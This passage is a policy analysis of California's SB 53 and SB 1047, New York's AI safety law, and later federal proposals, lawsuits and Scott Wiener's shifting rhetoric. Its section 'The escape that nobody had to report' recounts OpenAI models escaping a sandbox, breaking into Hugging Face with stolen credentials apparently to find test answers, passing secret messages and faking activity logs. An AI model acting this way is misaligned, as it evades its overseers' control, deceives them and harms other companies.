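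An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. By September 2025, Wiener had dropped the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million in response to opposition, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have led to a $100 million fine.

New York's law also became less strict. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the version legislators first passed prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that version's text with duties modelled on California's.

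### Why did Newsom sign SB 53?

Newsom signed a later bill that mentioned loss of control, which suggests that the sponsors' careful language was not what made a bill acceptable. The duties changed far more than the description of the danger, and in the direction companies wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

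Wiener's account also suggests that the duties mattered more. He told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". His office's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented SB 53 as a transparency bill based on the working group's principle of "trust, but verify". SB 1047's definition covered the same kind of catastrophe, but the bill was not mainly about transparency.

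The working group complicates this explanation because it influenced both the duties and the wording. Newsom had asked experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their answer. That would have made the bill easier to sign whether or not its findings mentioned loss of control. New York is only weak support for the explanation, since Hochul was copying an existing law, but there too the duties became lighter as the wording became more explicit about control.

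The concrete harms may still have been necessary. Nobody tried to pass a disclosure bill whose stated purpose was preventing extinction, and both states kept thresholds that a court could apply. The later laws show that a bill with light requirements could include loss of control and still become law, but they don't show whether a stricter bill could have done the same.

In a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener defended SB 53's focus on catastrophe. He said that other bills dealt with discrimination, job losses and deepfakes, and that SB 53 was never meant to cover every risk. He added that founders and engineers in San Francisco had raised catastrophic risk with him. He had given Lofgren much the same answer in 2024.

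In another interview that autumn, Lawfare's Kevin Frazier asked whether legislators from places such as Bakersfield and Modesto had needed help understanding AI. Wiener replied that a number of his colleagues were already quite knowledgeable. In 2024 he had defended the power grid example partly because people could easily understand it, a reason that matters less for an audience that knows the subject.

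### The escape that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack. It turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers and confined them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. They used stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

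The hack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. He told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody has reported that the attack on Hugging Face hurt anyone. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

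KQED wrote that the law excludes the type of test OpenAI was running. That reading can be challenged because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. An independent report by METR found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published its findings after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the logs. The state could still argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

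Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he was probably right. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the escape demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but that would have been hard to argue after hundreds of its agents had joined an attack on another company. The bill's reporting rule was more likely to apply when a model evaded control, although its definition of catastrophe did not mention this.

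Calvin told Mission Local that mandatory audits and stronger safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. But an auditor who visited once a year might not have found a software flaw that OpenAI itself didn't know about.

The hack quickly changed the politics. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In December, he was planning another order so that agencies could start preparing for new AI safety bills before they passed (KQED, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*). But Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another member of Congress from Silicon Valley, told Mission Local that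 they did not regret opposing SB 1047.

### Federal proposals and a lawsuit

By then some federal politicians had abandoned the sponsors' caution. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would cover the kind of system that doomers fear, even if that system had not killed anyone or done a set amount of damage.

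Anthropic was circulating a much milder federal bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the draft let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft therefore kept the word "catastrophic" but provided a narrower remedy than SB 1047, which did not require an imminent threat for a court order.

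In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Wiener had avoided such evidence in 2024, but the nonprofits needed to show a larger danger because they sought a much larger remedy. A chief executive's warning is good evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it does not prove that the risk is high or that developing a model is an unfair business practice.

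### How Wiener's language changed

In February 2026, Wiener was still defending the modest version, SB 53, saying it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That spring, his congressional campaign promised "common sense guard rails" in *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026). The platform began with shared benefits and the power of investors and chief executives, themes that Economic Security California Action had stressed in 2024.

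His tone changed after the Hugging Face attack. On 3 September he joined Bores and other lawmakers in calling for leading companies to slow AI development, but he did not ask for a complete pause. He told Mission Local that opponents had called him and his allies "doomers" and dismissed their warnings as science fiction, and said, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong."

That was partly true. An AI system had carried out a serious cyberattack without human direction, something many critics had treated as fantasy. But the attack had not caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and it was not evidence about biological weapons.

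In November Wiener won the seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Hours after the result, he spoke to MIT Technology Review about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He had just read a METR report that many people took as evidence that this was happening at Anthropic. "We need to slow this down," he said, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also wanted a strong federal regulator, audits and a kill switch.

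Wiener went further on 3 December, when he called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control", Lotz (2026) reported in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. He wanted the government to block it at least until strong guardrails existed, and to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training. In 2024 he had told a town hall that he did not want the government to decide which models companies could train.

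Wiener's campaign had received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that gets much of its money from Anthropic, so critics could again ask who was influencing him. But he called for a cap on computing for research and training after he had won, and the cap would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors. The new evidence is a better explanation than Anthropic's influence. He had also begun to ask for a cap that would be hard to justify by citing a $500 million blackout. None of these accounts quotes him as saying that AI could cause human extinction.
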